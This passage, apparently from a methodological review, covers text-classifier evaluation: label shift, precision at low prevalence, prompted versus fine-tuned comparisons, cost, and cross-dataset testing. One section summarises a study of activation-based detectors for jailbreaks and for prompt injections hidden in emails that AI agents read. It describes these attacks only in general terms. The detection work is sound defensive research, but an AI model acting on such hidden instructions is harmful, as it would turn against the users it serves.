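The correction can easily fail for illicit promotion, because sellers change their wording to escape detection. The benign texts can change too. Suppose the new platform carries many advertisements for legal casinos, and the classifier's false positive rate doubles to 0.116. If 5% of posts are still illicit, the classifier will flag 15.8% of all posts, and the formula will give an estimate of 11% illicit. Correcting the probabilities with that figure would make the classifier flag even more legal advertisements.

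Labelling a random sample of the new texts avoids the assumption. With 400 labelled texts and a prevalence of 5%, the 95% interval is about 3% to 7%, as narrow as the indirect estimate in the example above. The sample also shows whether the false positive rate has changed.

Sometimes a user has a proposed target mix from another source, such as a regulator's figures, and labelled cases arrive slowly. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) presents a test for this situation that stays valid even if the user checks the evidence after every new case. The test can confirm that the proposed correction is consistent with the data, but it does not estimate the size of the shift.

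### Precision at 5% prevalence

Label shift also changes what a test score means. Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the classifier:

precision = π′R / (π′R + (1 − π′)F)

A classifier with a recall of 0.947 and a false positive rate of 0.058 has a precision of 0.947 / (0.947 + 0.058) = 0.94 when half of the texts are illicit. If only 5% of 10,000 posts are illicit, and recall and the false positive rate stay the same, the classifier finds 474 of the 500 illicit posts and wrongly flags 551 of the 9,500 benign ones. Precision falls to 474 / 1,025 = 0.46, so more than half of the flagged posts are benign.

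| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Accuracy barely changes in this example only because the classifier is about equally accurate on both labels. At 5% prevalence, a program that never flags anything would be slightly more accurate than the classifier.

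With 32 retrieved exemplars, Wu and colleagues' classifier had a precision of 0.911 on a balanced mixture of search results and tweets, but 0.687 on unfiltered tweets, where its recall was 0.924. They attribute the drop to the method's tendency to flag borderline and disguised promotion, but a lower share of illicit posts could also explain it. With the false positive rate from the balanced test, 0.083, and the recall on unfiltered tweets, precision would fall to 0.687 if about 16% of those tweets were illicit.

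Recall, the false positive rate, and balanced accuracy (the average of the recall for each label) don't change when prevalence changes, as long as the texts within each label stay the same and the user keeps the same threshold. ROC-AUC doesn't change either. It doesn't depend on the threshold, so the user can't use it to check whether the threshold is right.

Precision and F1 change with the label mix, and so does accuracy unless every label has the same recall. Macro F1 also changes, because each label's F1 includes its precision. *Corrective In-Context Learning* (2025) uses macro F1 because most of its 17 datasets have uneven labels, but its scores still depend on the label mix. If a paper reports recall and the false positive rate, readers can calculate the precision to expect at their own prevalence.

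## Comparing with a fine-tuned model on equal terms

Anyone who has a labelled exemplar pool could also fine-tune a model on it, so this fine-tuned baseline is the natural comparison for retrieved exemplars. Published comparisons often change several things at once. If one method had more labels, a larger model or more careful tuning, the difference in scores reflects those advantages too.

### What to match and what to report

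- Both methods should have the same labelled texts. The count includes every text the retriever can search and every text used to choose settings.
- Both should use the same underlying model. If they can't, the comparison should give both sizes.
- Both should get similar tuning effort. Trying ten prompts but only one learning rate (the size of each training step) favours the prompt.
- Each method needs several runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix its random choices. The spread matters as well as the average.
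- Cost per thousand texts should include the tokens in the exemplars. Labelling and training are separate, one-off costs.
- Delay should include the slowest 1% or 5% of requests, because the median hides long waits.

Development texts are easy to leave out of the label count. Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, trained classifiers on as few as 64 labelled texts but, as they point out, chose the settings on a larger set of another 1,024. A project that copied this procedure would need 1,088 labels. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) also warns that results with few labels look too good when a large labelled development set was used to choose between models.

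One training run is not enough to judge a fine-tuned model. In the same experiments, 20 of 264 training runs with low-rank adaptation collapsed, meaning that the model did no better than always giving the most common label. Someone who trained only once and got such a run would conclude that training doesn't work.

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) is a good example of the tuning rule. It trains every baseline on the same 500 texts and uses the same validation texts to make every choice. For the fully fine-tuned models, it also tries a range of learning rates, runs three seeds, and uses validation scores to decide whether to stop training early.

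### Counting the labels in the illicit-promotion study

Wu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B 200 retrieved examples per prompt and got an F1 of 0.943. The same model scored 0.952 after low-rank adaptation on 4,480 labelled texts. They conclude that prompting with examples performs comparably with 22 times fewer labelled examples (4,480 divided by 200).

This division compares a training set with a single prompt, but the retriever picks a new set of 200 exemplars for each query text. The experiments with random exemplars drew them from the training set, and the paper describes no smaller pool for the retriever. The retriever could therefore search all 4,480 labelled texts, so limiting each prompt to 200 exemplars reduces the prompt's size but not the number of texts that need labels.

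Even if annotators labelled only the texts the retriever picks, they would have to label most of the pool, unless the retriever kept returning the same few texts. A retriever doesn't need labels to rank texts, so this approach is possible, and it would save work for a handful of query texts. But the test set has 1,120 texts, and each prompt contains 200 exemplars. That makes 1,120 × 200 = 224,000 exemplars, so each pool text appears in 50 prompts on average.

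The next table counts the labels available to each method. For the trained models, it gives the best result from one, two or three passes through the training data.

| Method | Labelled texts available | F1 | Benign texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adaptation | 280 | 0.854 | 30.1% |
| Low-rank adaptation | 560 | 0.867 | 27.0% |
| Low-rank adaptation | 1,120 | 0.917 | 15.7% |
| Low-rank adaptation | 2,240 | 0.930 | 12.7% |
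| Low-rank adaptation | 4,480 | 0.952 | 8.2% |
| 128 retrieved exemplars | 4,480 | 0.939 | 7.3% |
| 200 retrieved exemplars | 4,480 | 0.943 | 5.8% |

With 4,480 labels each, the two methods are about equally accurate. Their accuracies are 95.2% and 94.4%, a difference of about eight test texts, and the 95% interval for each is roughly ±1.3 points. The exemplars give fewer false alarms and the trained model misses fewer illicit texts, so a platform could reasonably choose either.

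A test of whether exemplars reduce the number of labels needed would have to limit the retriever to the same 280, 560 or 1,120 texts that the trained models had. The paper doesn't report such a test, but it does report that 32 to 64 exemplars gave about the same F1 as training on 280 or 560 texts. Those exemplars were drawn at random, so if the same draw were used for every query text, the user would need only 32 to 64 labels. That would be a real reduction, but much less than 22 times.

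Even this smaller saving may be overstated, because the models with few labels were probably undertrained. With 280 texts, F1 rose from 0.717 after one pass to 0.854 after three, when training stopped. The model would need 16 passes to process as many texts as the 4,480-text model did in one. Uddin and colleagues avoid this problem by training for about the same number of steps regardless of the number of labels.

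Exemplars did better with 13 classes, where 64 per prompt beat low-rank adaptation of the same model trained on all 5,200 texts. The retriever could presumably search those same texts, so both methods had the same labels available.

### The same 16 examples for both methods

Early comparisons often set GPT-3 against a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model 500 times smaller. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023), Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues removed this difference by testing fine-tuning and in-context learning on the same model family, OPT, in seven sizes from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They used 16 randomly drawn examples for both methods and repeated the comparison with ten sets of examples and up to three prompt formats.

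On new texts from the same dataset, the two methods did about equally well. The largest model averaged 71.4% with exemplars on a two-label version of MNLI. On QQP, 16 examples were too few for training to work, and only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always predicting the more common label.

Mosbach and colleagues matched the examples across the two methods, but they also used the labels in the full evaluation set to choose among versions of each fine-tuned model. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since anyone with that many labelled texts would do better to train on them. They did not retrieve any of the exemplars, and retrieval helps little when the pool holds 16 texts.

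### How many labels training needs to catch up

In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) looked for the number of labelled texts a fine-tuned model needs to overtake a prompted one. They fine-tuned two small encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, on growing numbers of labelled texts and compared them with prompted models, including GPT-4o-mini and several open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They ran each fine-tuning experiment 100 times and most of the others 20 times.

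They also define a stricter break-even point that allows for variation between runs. The trained model's average score minus one standard deviation must exceed the prompted model's average plus one standard deviation:

mean(trained) − SD(trained) > mean(prompted) + SD(prompted)

The table gives the number of labelled texts at which the best fine-tuned encoder reached each point.

| Dataset (number of labels) | Beats zero-shot | Beats random exemplars | Beats them by the stricter rule |
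|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (2) | 350 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| MRPC (2) | 350 | 375 | 700 |
| CoLA (2) | 350 | 500 | not reached |
| BoolQ (2) | 4,250 | 5,000 | not reached |
| AG News (4) | 40 | 300 | 800 |
| TREC (6) | 30 | 250 | 600 |
| SNIPS (7) | 30 | 50 | not reached |
| DBpedia (14) | 40 | 50 | 100 |

Pecher and colleagues report an average break-even point of 100 labels, or two to three times as many when variation is taken into account. An average is not very informative here because the break-even points vary so widely. Against random exemplars, those in the table range from 50 to 9,000 labels, with a median of about 340. The table uses the best model for each method, while the figure of 100 seems to come from results for all the models, including weak ones.

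Fine-tuned models needed fewer training examples to match the language model on the datasets with more than two labels. On SST-2, a language model can already recognize praise, so a small encoder needs thousands of reviews to match it. Topic and intent labels depend more on where the dataset's makers drew the boundaries between them, which an encoder can learn from fairly few texts.

The exemplars in this study were drawn at random, and most of the variation between runs came from that draw. Retrieving exemplars instead would remove much of this variation and usually raise the score, so the break-even points would probably be higher.

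### Retrieving from the training set

*From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) compares a language model that uses retrieved examples with two small fine-tuned encoders on a detailed category scheme called Flipkart L3. Both approaches use the same labelled data. The scores are macro F1 out of 100.

| Labelled data | ModernBERT, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Retrieval method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 80.0 | 81.7 | 76.7 |
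| 10% (about three texts per category) | 23.2 | 31.8 | 70.2 |

Cutting the labels by 90% lowered the retrieval method's score by 6.5 points and the encoders' scores by about 50 or more. This is much better evidence than the illicit-promotion study that retrieval needs fewer labels, because here the retriever also had only the reduced set. With all the data, roughly 30 texts per category, fine-tuning was ahead by 3 to 5 points. For these models, the break-even point is somewhere between 10% of the labels and all of them.

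The comparison is less equal in other ways. The retrieval method also adds written knowledge about easily confused categories, so retrieval alone may not explain its score. The encoders are far smaller than a typical language model, and ordinary fine-tuning makes poor use of only three texts per category.

In Uddin and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa-large averaged 84.7% on 11 datasets after ordinary fine-tuning and 90.5% after prompt-based fine-tuning, with 16 texts per class for training and another 16 for choosing settings. Prompt-based fine-tuning puts each text into a sentence with a blank, such as "It was ___", and trains the model to fill in a word that stands for the label. When labels are scarce, a comparison that includes only ordinary fine-tuning can therefore make training look worse than it is.

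### Three comparisons from 2026 without retrieval

Most recent comparisons with commercial models give the model either no examples or a fixed set. These comparisons may understate how well it could perform with examples retrieved from a labelled pool.

Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, classified Reddit posts by whether they concerned anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder or suicidal thoughts. MentalBERT, an encoder with 110 million parameters pretrained on mental-health text, reached an F1 of 0.831 on the anxiety label after training on 29,558 posts. On a subsample of 5,000 test posts, two commercial models were tested zero-shot, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna scored 0.806 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.846.

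The two commercial models differ by 4.0 points and fall on either side of MentalBERT, so a study that tested only one of them could have found MentalBERT better or worse, depending on which it used. Part of the gap arises because GPT-5.6-luna gave no valid label for 15.1% of posts, which counted as errors, while Claude Sonnet 5 always gave one. Restricting the output to valid labels would probably have raised GPT-5.6-luna's score.

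The trained models also relied more on the word "anxiety" and its variants, which appear in 69.3% of the anxiety posts. When Huynh and Pham deleted all condition names, MentalBERT's score fell to 0.702 and GPT-5.6-luna's to 0.720, reversing their order. They did not run this test on Claude Sonnet 5. The scores without condition names are more relevant for a tool meant to find people who haven't yet named their condition.

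Fine-tuning showed its clearest advantage in Dobrovolskyi (2026), *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*. The model had to sort documents into seven categories, such as credentials, medical records and safe documents, and then into 51 subcategories. Dobrovolskyi fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model, on 78,358 samples, more than half of them generated by GPT-4.

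| Model | Category accuracy | Subcategory accuracy | Seconds per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B, fine-tuned | 95.0% | 48.2% | 4.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, untrained | 86.3% | 19.0% | about 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.9% | 23.0% | about 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79.9% | 22.5% | about 13 |
| GPT-5 | 76.9% | 11.6% | about 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.4% | 21.0% | about 14 |

Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model already beat the best commercial model by 6.4 points on categories. Fine-tuning added 8.7 points, bringing the lead to 15.1. The commercial models also wrongly flagged 22% to 63% of safe documents as sensitive, compared with 2% for the fine-tuned model.

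Training made a larger difference on subcategories, partly because it taught the model which names to use. GPT-5 invented its own names, such as "credentials.aws_access_key_id". Exemplars retrieved from the training set would have shown it the valid names, but the study did not test this. The main test documents were also synthetic, like much of the training data. The fine-tuned model's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 shrank to about 7 points on documents from public datasets.

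*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* compared fine-tuned encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four datasets. The few-shot prompts used the same examples for every text. The encoders scored 3.3 points higher than the prompted models on AG News and 0.6 points higher on DBpedia. The two approaches were level on SST-2, and Claude scored 1.6 points higher than the encoders on the IMDB film reviews. The encoders were trained on 25,000 to 560,000 labelled texts, far more than most projects have.

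The table shows which prompted results used retrieval. Its scores are not comparable between rows, because the tasks and measures differ.

| Study | Exemplars | Best prompted score | Best trained score | Labelled texts for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, two labels | 200, retrieved | 0.943 | 0.952 | 4,480 |
| *From Confusion to Clarity*, all data | Retrieved | 76.7 | 81.7 | About 30 per category |
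| Huynh and Pham, anxiety label | None | 0.846 | 0.831 | 29,558 |
| Dobrovolskyi, seven categories | None | 86.3% | 95.0% | 78,358, including validation |
| *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, SST-2 | Fixed | 94.41 | 94.42 | 47,144 |

### Fitting a classifier to a frozen encoder

A third option uses the labels without prompting a large model or changing an encoder's weights. Uddin and colleagues had Claude write programs that put each text into short sentences with a blank and pass them through RoBERTa-large. The programs then fit simple classifiers to the encoder's internal representations by solving equations directly, without the repeated small adjustments of ordinary training. Claude is not used to classify new texts.

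All the methods in the next table had the same labelled texts. It gives average accuracy, in percent, on 11 datasets.

| Training labels | Frozen encoder | Full fine-tuning | Low-rank adaptation | Prompt-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 per class | 90.03 | 84.71 | 86.24 | 90.50 |
| 64 | 91.30 | 87.82 | 88.35 | 91.91 |
| 512 | 93.77 | 93.22 | 93.42 | 93.85 |
| 8,192 | 94.99 | 94.65 | 94.63 | 95.08 |

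On 11 datasets, the frozen encoder clearly beats the two common kinds of fine-tuning when labels are scarce, and beats them by a few tenths of a point when labels are plentiful. However, those datasets influenced the method's design. On six others, prompt-based fine-tuning beat the frozen encoder by 1.4 points with 16 labels per class and by 1.3 points with 8,192.

The method never collapsed in 329 runs, but it processes each text 17 times, while a fine-tuned encoder processes it once. Fitting the method to SST-2 with 512 labeled examples took 8.9 minutes, while fine-tuning with two learning rates took about 4. With 8,192 labeled examples, the method can need 7.2 gigabytes of storage per task, compared with about 3 megabytes for a low-rank adapter.

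Adding labelled examples to the encoder's input gained at most 0.17 points, below the threshold set in advance. RoBERTa-large is much smaller than the models that learn well from examples in their input, so this result is weak evidence about prompting. The study also didn't test a large prompted model, so it doesn't show how the frozen encoder compares with one given retrieved examples.

### Cost and delay

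The cost study gives the most detailed figures, using January 2026 prices. For each dataset, the table compares the most accurate encoder with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the more accurate of its two settings. That setting was fixed exemplars on IMDB and SST-2 and zero-shot on the others.

| Dataset | Encoder, cost per 1,000 texts | Claude, cost per 1,000 texts | Encoder, median delay | Claude, median delay |
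|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | $0.033 | $2.12 | 0.62 s | 1.31 s |
| SST-2 | $0.008 | $0.60 | 0.15 s | 1.11 s |
| AG News | $0.010 | $0.44 | 0.19 s | 1.43 s |
| DBpedia | $0.011 | $0.75 | 0.21 s or less | 1.13 s |

Claude cost 44 to 77 times as much per text as a fine-tuned encoder. On IMDB, including examples in the prompt nearly doubled Claude's cost, from $1.17 to $2.12 per thousand texts, and raised F1 by only 0.03 points. Claude was also slower, and the gap was wider for the slowest requests than for typical ones. On AG News, the slowest 1% of requests took more than 4.6 seconds with Claude and more than 0.5 seconds with the encoder. On IMDB, however, GPT-4o's median delay was 0.34 seconds, about half that of the most accurate encoder, which ran on two CPU cores.

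These prices assume that the encoder's server is busy all the time, and they leave out labelling and training. A project can include both by working out how many texts it must classify before training pays for itself:

n = (cost of extra labels + cost of training) / (prompted cost per text − trained cost per text)

Suppose fine-tuning needs 1,000 more labels than prompting, at 10 cents each. On SST-2, Claude costs about $0.00059 more per text than the encoder, so using the encoder saves enough to cover the extra $100 after about 170,000 texts, plus a little more to cover training. If the retriever searches the same labelled texts that the encoder would train on, there are no extra labels to buy, and the savings only have to cover the computing cost of training, which is small for an encoder. Anyone who believed the 22-fold claim would therefore greatly overestimate how long prompting stays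 cheaper.

### Conditions that favour each method

The table is a guide to which method to try first. Where two rows apply, as when a project has few labels but millions of texts, the team should test both methods on the same labelled texts.

| Condition | Try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many categories with only a few labelled texts each | Retrieved exemplars | With about three texts per category, retrieval scored 70.2 and the better encoder 31.8 |
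| Categories or definitions that change often | Retrieved exemplars | Someone has to relabel the affected texts either way, but nobody has to retrain a model |
| No labelled pool, and a task that general knowledge covers | A strong model, zero-shot | Claude Sonnet 5 matched or beat encoders trained on 29,558 posts |
| Two familiar labels, such as positive and negative | A prompted model | On SST-2, encoders needed 9,000 labels to overtake random exemplars |
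| Stable categories with dozens or hundreds of labelled texts each | A fine-tuned encoder | Training was ahead on AG News, DBpedia and the full Flipkart data |
| Millions of texts, or a strict limit on delay | A fine-tuned encoder | It cost about a fiftieth as much per text or less, with fewer long waits |
| A detailed in-house scheme and tens of thousands of labelled texts | A fine-tuned language model | Training raised accuracy on 51 security subcategories from 19.0% to 48.2% |
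| Many tasks that share one encoder, with no means of training it | A classifier on the frozen encoder | It matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on average on 11 datasets |
| Texts that must not leave the organisation | A local model, prompted or trained | Both methods work on an organisation's own computers |

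## Designing a test across datasets

Nearly all the comparisons so far took their exemplars, training texts and test texts from a single dataset, collected and labelled by the same people, usually from the same places. A project that uses an old pool on a new platform, or a published pool on its own texts, needs a test that takes labels from one dataset, the source, and measures accuracy on another, the target.

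### What an ordinary split can hide

The two kinds of test can give very different results, as Fomin (2026) found in *When Benchmarks Lie*. Fomin collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include jailbreaks, which try to make a model break its safety rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in emails or other material that an AI agent reads. The benign ones include ordinary questions and office emails. The main classifier was a logistic regression on activations, the numbers that Llama-3.1-8B computes internally as it processes a prompt.

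In ordinary cross-validation, Fomin mixed all the datasets, split them into five parts, and tested each part with a classifier trained on the other four. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, Fomin tested each dataset with a classifier trained on all the others. ROC-AUC, which measures ranking, was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test. With activations from three other models, the gap between the two tests was 8.0 to 16.5 points.

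In cross-validation, the training data includes other prompts from the same dataset as each test prompt, so a classifier can do well by recognising datasets. Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the first, and 96.6% of the time using a larger set of features that another network had extracted from the model. Always naming the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time. Six datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so recognising the dataset was often enough to determine the label.

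That is not the whole explanation, since five datasets with a real mixture of labels still had an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points. Fomin doesn't claim to have proved the cause. Removing 14 features that seemed tied to particular datasets changed ROC-AUC by only 0.1 points.

Fomin trained these classifiers, so the gap may be a different size with prompting. But a retriever could cause a similar problem. Suppose the pool contains thousands of harmless office emails, and the new dataset consists of emails with hidden instructions. The nearest examples will mostly be office emails labelled benign, which will bias the model towards the wrong answer.

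### Choosing datasets that share a construct

The datasets should share a construct, which means that their labels are meant to measure the same thing. Jiang and colleagues tested their selector with exemplars from one dataset and test texts from another, using film reviews, customer reviews and Subj. Film reviews are a sensible source of exemplars for customer reviews because both have positive and negative labels. But a model cannot learn what Subj's label "subjective" means from a review labelled "positive", so the pairs that include Subj instead test whether exemplars from a different task help.

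How researchers choose target datasets also affects the result. According to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), the BOSS benchmark's developers chose targets whose texts differed from the source's and on which a baseline model did much worse. These criteria make the test demanding, but the second builds a large performance drop into the result. To estimate performance on a typical new dataset, researchers should choose the targets before seeing any scores.

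Datasets that closely resemble each other should not count as separate evidence. Fomin merged two collections of password-extraction attempts because they used the same system prompt, leaving 17 datasets to hold out. Fomin kept AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, separate. Accuracy on harmful requests was 26.5 points lower when Fomin held out both at once than when one remained in the training data.

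### Reconciling the label definitions

Two datasets can measure the same concept but label it by different rules. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had to match two such schemes in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*. Their source dataset, OLID, records whether a post is offensive, whether the offence has a target, and whether that target is an individual, a group or something else. Their target dataset, MLMA, gives each post one or more of six labels: normal, offensive, abusive, hateful, disrespectful and fearful.

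They counted a post as not offensive if its only label was "normal", and as offensive otherwise. They also matched the types of target, but left out the question of whether a post has a target. MLMA's makers found their posts by searching for words about identity, so nearly every offensive post had a target, and forcing a match would have added errors.

Leaving a label out is often the right decision. *Beyond the Fold* (2026), which uses leave-one-dataset-out to test how well models recognize facial movements, notes that some datasets have no annotations for certain movements. A missing annotation doesn't mean that the movement was absent, so the test should score only the labels annotated in both datasets.

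Ren and colleagues' rule for "offensive" is more debatable because it includes posts labeled only "fearful". A researcher can check a rule like this by relabeling about 100 texts from each dataset using the other dataset's codebook. If the new labels disagree with the old ones on 15% of the texts, part of any drop in accuracy comes from the definitions rather than the classifier.

More exemplars will not remove that part. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, analyse a classifier with two labels that takes a vote over n retrieved exemplars. If the pool is large enough, its error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most

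ε + C × n^(−(β + 1)/2)

Here ε is an upper limit on the share of target texts for which the source's labels may be a poor guide. C is a constant that grows as the two datasets differ more, and β is larger when fewer texts lie near the boundary between the labels. With β = 1, going from 8 to 32 exemplars cuts the second term to a quarter, but ε stays the same. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only the source's labels can guarantee an excess error below ε/2, which is 5 percentage points if ε is 10%.

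One test used sentences that several people had rated for sentiment, with about 40% disagreement. Each rater's labels in turn served as the correct answers, and Qwen3.5-4B received exemplars from that rater, from that rater and 100 others, from all 1,481 raters, or from the others only. Results got steadily worse as the rater's own judgements made up less of the pool. Random exemplars from the rater did better than similar texts that other people had labelled. Using a larger model with 27 billion parameters did not remove the problem.

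### Removing copies across datasets

Public datasets often borrow from the same websites or from one another. In Fomin's collection, 10.5% of the texts were exact copies across datasets, and all of these copies were benign. When a whole dataset is held out for testing, copies of its texts in other datasets stay in the training data. The scores on some benign datasets may therefore be slightly too high, although Fomin writes that holding out a whole dataset eliminates this leak.

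Retrieval makes such copies more harmful, because the retriever will rank a copy of the query text first. The user should compare every target text with every source text and delete matches from the pool, including those with small changes in wording. Comparing the labels before deleting anything is useful, because if the two datasets label the same text differently, their definitions probably differ.

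### Three sources of exemplars

Papers use similar words for three different conditions. In transfer, all the exemplars come from source datasets. In adaptation without retraining, they come from the target dataset's labelled texts, kept separate from its test texts. The zero-shot condition uses no exemplars. Each condition needs a fine-tuned baseline with access to the same labels.

| Condition | Labelled texts available | Fair fine-tuned baseline |
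|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Source datasets only | A model trained on the same source texts and tested on the target without further training |
| Adaptation without retraining | The target's own pool | A model trained on the same target texts |
| Zero-shot | None for this task | A model trained only on other tasks |

If the adaptation pool includes source texts as well as target texts, the fine-tuned model should be trained on both. Ren and colleagues, for example, train a model on OLID and then continue training it on 50, 200 or 500 texts from MLMA.

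*Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (2025) describes a suitable baseline for the zero-shot condition, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. To classify a news report, the user asks the model whether "This text is about sport" follows from the report, then repeats the question for the other topics. The model needs no labelled news reports.

The word "zero-shot" causes much of the confusion. Ren and colleagues use it for a model trained on OLID and tested on MLMA, a setup listed as transfer in the table above. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, use it for a prompt without exemplars or training on the task. Both usages are valid, but the resulting scores measure different things.

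The most misleading comparison is between a model prompted with examples retrieved from the target dataset's training texts and a model fine-tuned on another dataset. The prompted model would probably win, but only it would have used labels from the target dataset. The result would show how much those labels help, but little about prompting.

### Fixing the prompt and k without the target's labels

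In a transfer test, the target's labels should be used only to compute the final score. If a user tries ten prompts on the target and reports the best score, that choice relies on labels that a new project would not have. The effect can be large. Fomin tried four prompts that asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether a text was malicious, and the share of prompt injections it caught ranged from 11.0% to 93.0%. The prompt that caught the most also flagged 18.9% of the benign texts.

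*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes three ways to choose settings, which also work for a prompt and for the number of exemplars, k:

- **Source validation** uses development texts from the source datasets. It is simple, but the exemplars and the texts to classify come from the same datasets, so they are more alike than they will be in the real test.
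- **Leave-one-source-out** repeats the real test within the sources. With A, B and C as sources and D as the target, the user classifies C with exemplars from A and B, B with exemplars from A and C, and A with exemplars from B and C. The setting with the best average then goes to D.
- **Target validation**, also called the oracle, uses labelled texts from the target. It suits adaptation, provided that the label count includes those texts. In a transfer test, it gives an optimistic score.

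The second method suits transfer best, and it takes less work with a prompted model than with a trained one because there is no new model to train each time.

Whether a method seems to work can depend on which data researchers use to choose its settings. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) recounts an experiment on coloured digits in which most of the gains from special training methods vanished once researchers stopped using the test data to choose settings. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends using several test datasets if researchers do choose settings with target labels, because it is harder to fit a setting to several datasets at once.

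A transfer prompt may include the target dataset's codebook, as long as this is reported, because written definitions are not labelled texts. But the exemplars will still follow the source dataset's codebook, and Mishra and colleagues found that models often follow exemplar labels when these conflict with written definitions.

### Every pair, or all datasets but one

With K datasets, there are K(K − 1) ways to pair one source with a different target. Five datasets give 20 pairs. Leave-one-dataset-out needs only five runs, one for each target Dᵢ:

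scoreᵢ = score on Dᵢ with a pool of all datasets except Dᵢ

Testing a prompted model across datasets only requires excluding one dataset from retrieval. The main cost is the model calls, since testing every pair of source and target datasets means classifying each target text once for each source.

Testing pairs of datasets shows which source suits which target. Each pair needs a test in both directions, because performance can drop in one direction but not the other. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), a classifier trained on the PAN CLEF dataset had an F1 of 96.94 on that dataset and 67.23 on another, COLING. Classifiers trained on COLING scored 78.05 to 82.84 on PAN CLEF, about as well as on COLING itself.

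Leave-one-dataset-out better matches a project that will use several labelled datasets to classify texts from a new source. Zhu and colleagues warn against pooling all available sources by default, because a small pool with suitable labels can do better than a large one. A user who has the scores for each pair can check whether the combined pool beats the best single source. Recording which dataset each exemplar came from also helps, since a very large source may supply most of them.

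When a target differs from the source in two ways, an extra target can help to separate them. MLMA has posts in English, French and Arabic, while OLID has only English ones. Ren and colleagues treat the drop from OLID to MLMA's English posts as the effect of changing datasets. They subtract it from the drop on the French or Arabic posts to get the effect of language:

language effect = drop on French posts − drop on English posts

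Changing datasets had a much larger effect. The subtraction is only approximate because the share of non-offensive posts also differs between the languages, from 11.8% in English to 27.3% in Arabic, which affects the macro F1 scores.

Whichever design a project uses, it should report results for each target dataset separately. Fomin reports a ROC-AUC of 0.912, but accuracy on individual datasets ranges from 42.8% on HarmBench to 99.6% on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions. Accuracy on HarmBench is the same as recall because all its prompts are malicious, while accuracy on Dolly is one minus the false positive rate because all its prompts are benign. ROC-AUC can't be calculated for a dataset with a single label, because it measures how well a classifier ranks texts from one class above texts from the other.

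### Reading a source-target table

The next table shows invented accuracies, in percent, for a prompted model on three datasets. The diagonal scores, from 84 to 76, measure adaptation, because the exemplars come from the target dataset's own pool. The other six scores in the first three rows measure transfer.

| Exemplars from | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 72 | 70 |
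| B | 77 | 80 | 66 |
| C | 75 | 72 | 76 |
| None (zero-shot) | 74 | 73 | 66 |

Five numbers summarise it:

- In-dataset mean: (84 + 80 + 76) / 3 = 80
- Cross-dataset mean: (72 + 70 + 77 + 66 + 75 + 72) / 6 = 72
- Average drop: 80 − 72 = 8 points
- Worst case: 66, with exemplars from B tested on C
- Gain over zero-shot: 72 − (74 + 73 + 66) / 3 = 72 − 71 = 1 point

The gain over the zero-shot score is the most useful of these for deciding whether to borrow another dataset's labels. Here the target's own exemplars add 9 points, and exemplars from elsewhere add 1. On dataset B, borrowed exemplars lower accuracy from 73% to 72%, regardless of source.

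For a single pair, the drop depends on the starting point. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, define two versions:

source drop = score on the source with its own labels − transfer score

target drop = score on the target with its own labels − transfer score

For exemplars from A tested on C, the source drop is 84 − 70 = 14 points and the target drop is 76 − 70 = 6 points. The source drop is 8 points larger because C is harder than A, even with its own exemplars. In tests of prompted models on seven tasks, Calderon and colleagues found that differences in difficulty accounted for 71% to 99% of the variation in source drops, but only 25% to 55% of the variation in target drops.

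The target drop can also show a loss that the source drop does not. The classifiers trained on COLING scored almost as well on PAN CLEF as on COLING, but the one trained on PAN CLEF scored 96.94 there, at least 14 points more than any of them. For a prompted model, the target drop is the adaptation score minus the transfer score, so it shows how much the project could gain by labelling some of its own texts.

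A small drop doesn't show that a classifier is good, since one that guessed at random would have no drop at all. Suppose a fine-tuned model averages 88% within datasets and 76% across them. Its drop is 12 points, compared with 8 for the prompted model, but it is 4 points more accurate on unfamiliar datasets. A cautious user might still prefer the prompted model, whose worst score is 66%, if the fine-tuned model's worst were 58%.

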